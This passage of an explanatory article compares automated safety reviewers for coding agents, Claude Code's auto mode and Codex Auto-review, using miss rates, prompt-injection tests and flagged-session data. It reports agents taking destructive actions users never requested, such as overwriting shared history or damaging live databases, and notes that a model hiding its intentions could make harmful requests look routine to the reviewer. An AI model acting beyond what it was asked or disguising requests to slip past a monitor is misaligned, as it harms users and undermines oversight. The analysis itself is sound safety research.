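| Auto mode, real use at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Codex Auto-review, synthetic overeager cases and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% of those reviewed | 31.9% |

OpenAI's reviewer looks better than Anthropic's here, but the dangerous cases it was tested on were synthetic. The 0.9% is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because some users may have approved something dangerous without reading it.

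The results on ambiguous requests are much worse. The reviewer blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it judged and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Including file edits that it allowed without review, auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult, and they say their findings don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. But people often make vague requests, such as "Sort out my expenses", without specifying which receipts the agent may delete.

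Anthropic later strengthened the reviewer with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Anthropic reports that by August the reviewer missed 7% of Apollo's synthetic attacks, down from 12%. Apollo kept some attacks secret, and the reviewer caught about half of the secret ones it had previously missed, so it hadn't just learned to recognise particular examples. The 7% and 12% aren't comparable with the 17%, because Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted.

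Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with the permission checks off. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review. That is a much larger reduction, though the sandbox may account for part of it. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

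### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Some mistakes happen because the reviewer lacks information. The same command to clear out old build files can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on what is in a file the command calls. A reviewer that reads only the command can't tell the two apart, so making it stricter would block both.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives the reviewer a short report of what happened. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

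One experiment paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that had the same user request and command, but the code behind the command did no damage. When the reviewer saw only the conversation, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. When the reviewer also saw a report of the command's observed effects, harm fell to 7.8% and false blocks to 1.0%. This check added about half a second per approved command. Asking a model to predict the effects also reduced harm, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

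Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode on 682 programming tasks that could easily lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran without any approval, but the agent also completed fewer tasks safely (44.0%, compared with 57.4%). Replacing the built-in reviewer with Caper cut harm to 10.0%. A Claude user would probably see different figures, because both the agent and the reviewer were models from other companies. The run without approval also used different software around the agent. The effect of switching to Caper is more informative, because both of those runs used Claude Code and the same two models.

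A trial run works well for files and databases on the agent's own machine, but helps much less with an expense claim. The report could show that the agent tried to contact the expense site. It couldn't show the result of submitting the claim, because restoring the snapshot wouldn't undo a submission to a real employer.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

Tests can't show how much harm people suffer in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to measure this with real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of seven out of ten meant damage like deleting rows from a live company database.

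Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at that level or above, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the safety systems flag each kind of session. They therefore don't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half. Suppose that, out of 100,000 sessions in each mode, the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions, of which 63 contain serious harm, and 3,000 auto mode sessions, of which 72 do. The shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though more auto mode sessions contain serious harm. This would happen whenever the systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

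The systems might flag auto mode sessions more often because those sessions run longer and contain more actions that look suspicious. An action that the reviewer blocked could also trigger a flag without having done any damage. The systems might instead flag manual sessions more often, in which case the comparison would understate auto mode's advantage. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

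The users also differed, since auto mode was still optional and nobody was assigned to a mode at random. Developers who work on live systems have good reason to approve actions by hand, as Chad Kunsman does at Gusto, but they also have more opportunities to damage a live database. Their riskier work could make manual approval look more dangerous than it is. The gap at lower severity levels counts somewhat against this explanation, since working on live systems matters less for minor damage. Careful people may also have preferred manual approval, which would make it look safer than it is.

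Some of the "manual" sessions may have had permission rules that let harmful commands run without a prompt. If so, the comparison shows how people use the product, but not how well they judge the prompts they see.

A random sample of all sessions would remove the flagging problem, but it would have to be huge. If 63 sessions in 100,000 contained serious harm, a sample of 10,000 would probably include only about six. It is understandable that Anthropic started with flagged sessions, but the comparison is still weak evidence that auto mode reduces harm, and it can't show by how much.

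### Shared blind spots

An automated reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer is itself a Claude model, by default Claude Sonnet 5 in the current version. If the agent interprets "old branches" as including the ones on the server, a similar model may do the same.

Harm is more likely when the agent and the reviewer share the same misunderstandings. If an agent takes a dangerous action once in 1,000 steps and the reviewer independently misses 17% of those actions, about one in 5,900 steps does harm. If the two models share the misunderstanding behind half of the dangerous actions, and the reviewer misses all of those and 17% of the rest, the rate rises to about one in 1,700. Anthropic's 52 real actions already include some of this overlap, because they were Claude's own mistakes and a Claude model reviewed them. Synthetic cases may not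 include it.

Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent's training pushes it to complete the task, so it may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This division should help with overeagerness, as should keeping the agent's arguments from the reviewer. Neither will help much with a false belief that both models learned in training.

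A reviewer model from another company might help with that. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) tried this in a pilot with 20 paired pieces of work, and the second model found some significant problems. But it reviewed finished work, not actions waiting for approval, and 20 pairs are too few to show how much a different company's model adds.

### Wishes the user never stated

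In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

If a user tells Claude "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even when its usual rules would allow them. But it rereads these instructions from the conversation each time, so they no longer apply if compaction removes them, as it apparently removed Summer Yue's. Anthropic recommends that users who need certainty set a permission rule instead.

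Permission to do something dangerous has to be specific. Telling Claude "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) isn't enough; the user must also name the branch. This is sensible, but users have to anticipate the exact action, and many will specify it only after the action is blocked.

Actions that don't look dangerous are harder to check. The employee might want to talk to the manager before the agent emails the hotel. The address is correct, the message is polite and the employee asked the agent to sort out the bill, so the reviewer has no reason to block it. A better model wouldn't fix this if the employee had never mentioned wanting to talk to the manager first.

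Claude Code and Codex still leave some decisions to the user. In Claude Code, a rule set to "ask" still prompts the user in auto mode. In Codex, requests to operate a new desktop app go to the user instead of the automated reviewer. Codex users can also override some refusals by approving a denied action for one retry. The reviewer checks the action again, and can still refuse it if its policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial.

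### No guarantee

Both companies warn against relying on the reviewer alone. OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee", and Anthropic says auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Even if the reviewer stops 83% of dangerous actions, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 53% (1 − 0.83⁴). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

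The reviewer also can't stop an action that never reaches it. In Codex, that includes everything the agent does inside the sandbox, where it could still delete a folder it has permission to change. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because it could make a harmful request look routine. They recommend other monitoring for such models, including reading the agent's reasoning.

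The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode works better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed in Anthropic's study of testers, and wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Restricting access in this way is compatible with automated review. OpenAI uses both for its own persistent agents, and also gives the agents separate identities and keeps records of what they do.

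### A careful person, a tired one or no check

Anthropic wrote in March that whether missing 17% is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". For people who would otherwise turn off all checks, an automated reviewer is an improvement as long as it catches something and doesn't encourage them to give the agent riskier work.

Auto mode also looks much better than people who approve prompts half-attentively. In Anthropic's study, it stopped 89% of dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Having the testers check its decisions would have raised its rate only to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 commands it missed. A person who saw only a few selected questions a day might add more.

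How the automated check compares with a careful person is less certain, because the two main tests are biased in opposite directions. In one, the testers had no files of their own at risk, which probably made them perform worse than real users would. In the other, some of the 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action, so the set includes dangers that people had already caught. The reviewer's 17% miss rate on that set therefore doesn't show that people in general would do better.

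The right comparison also depends on who is choosing. A company setting a default has to consider what all its users were doing before, including those with very broad permission rules. Someone choosing for themselves should consider their own habits, which vary during the day. The same employee may approve the fortieth shell command with little thought and then read every line of a claim for $1,140. The automated reviewer would be replacing a tired person when it checks the shell command, but when it checks the claim it may well be replacing a careful person who knows things it doesn't.

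If people who saw only a few consequential requests caught more than 89% of the dangerous ones, replacing their approval with an automated check would make them less safe.
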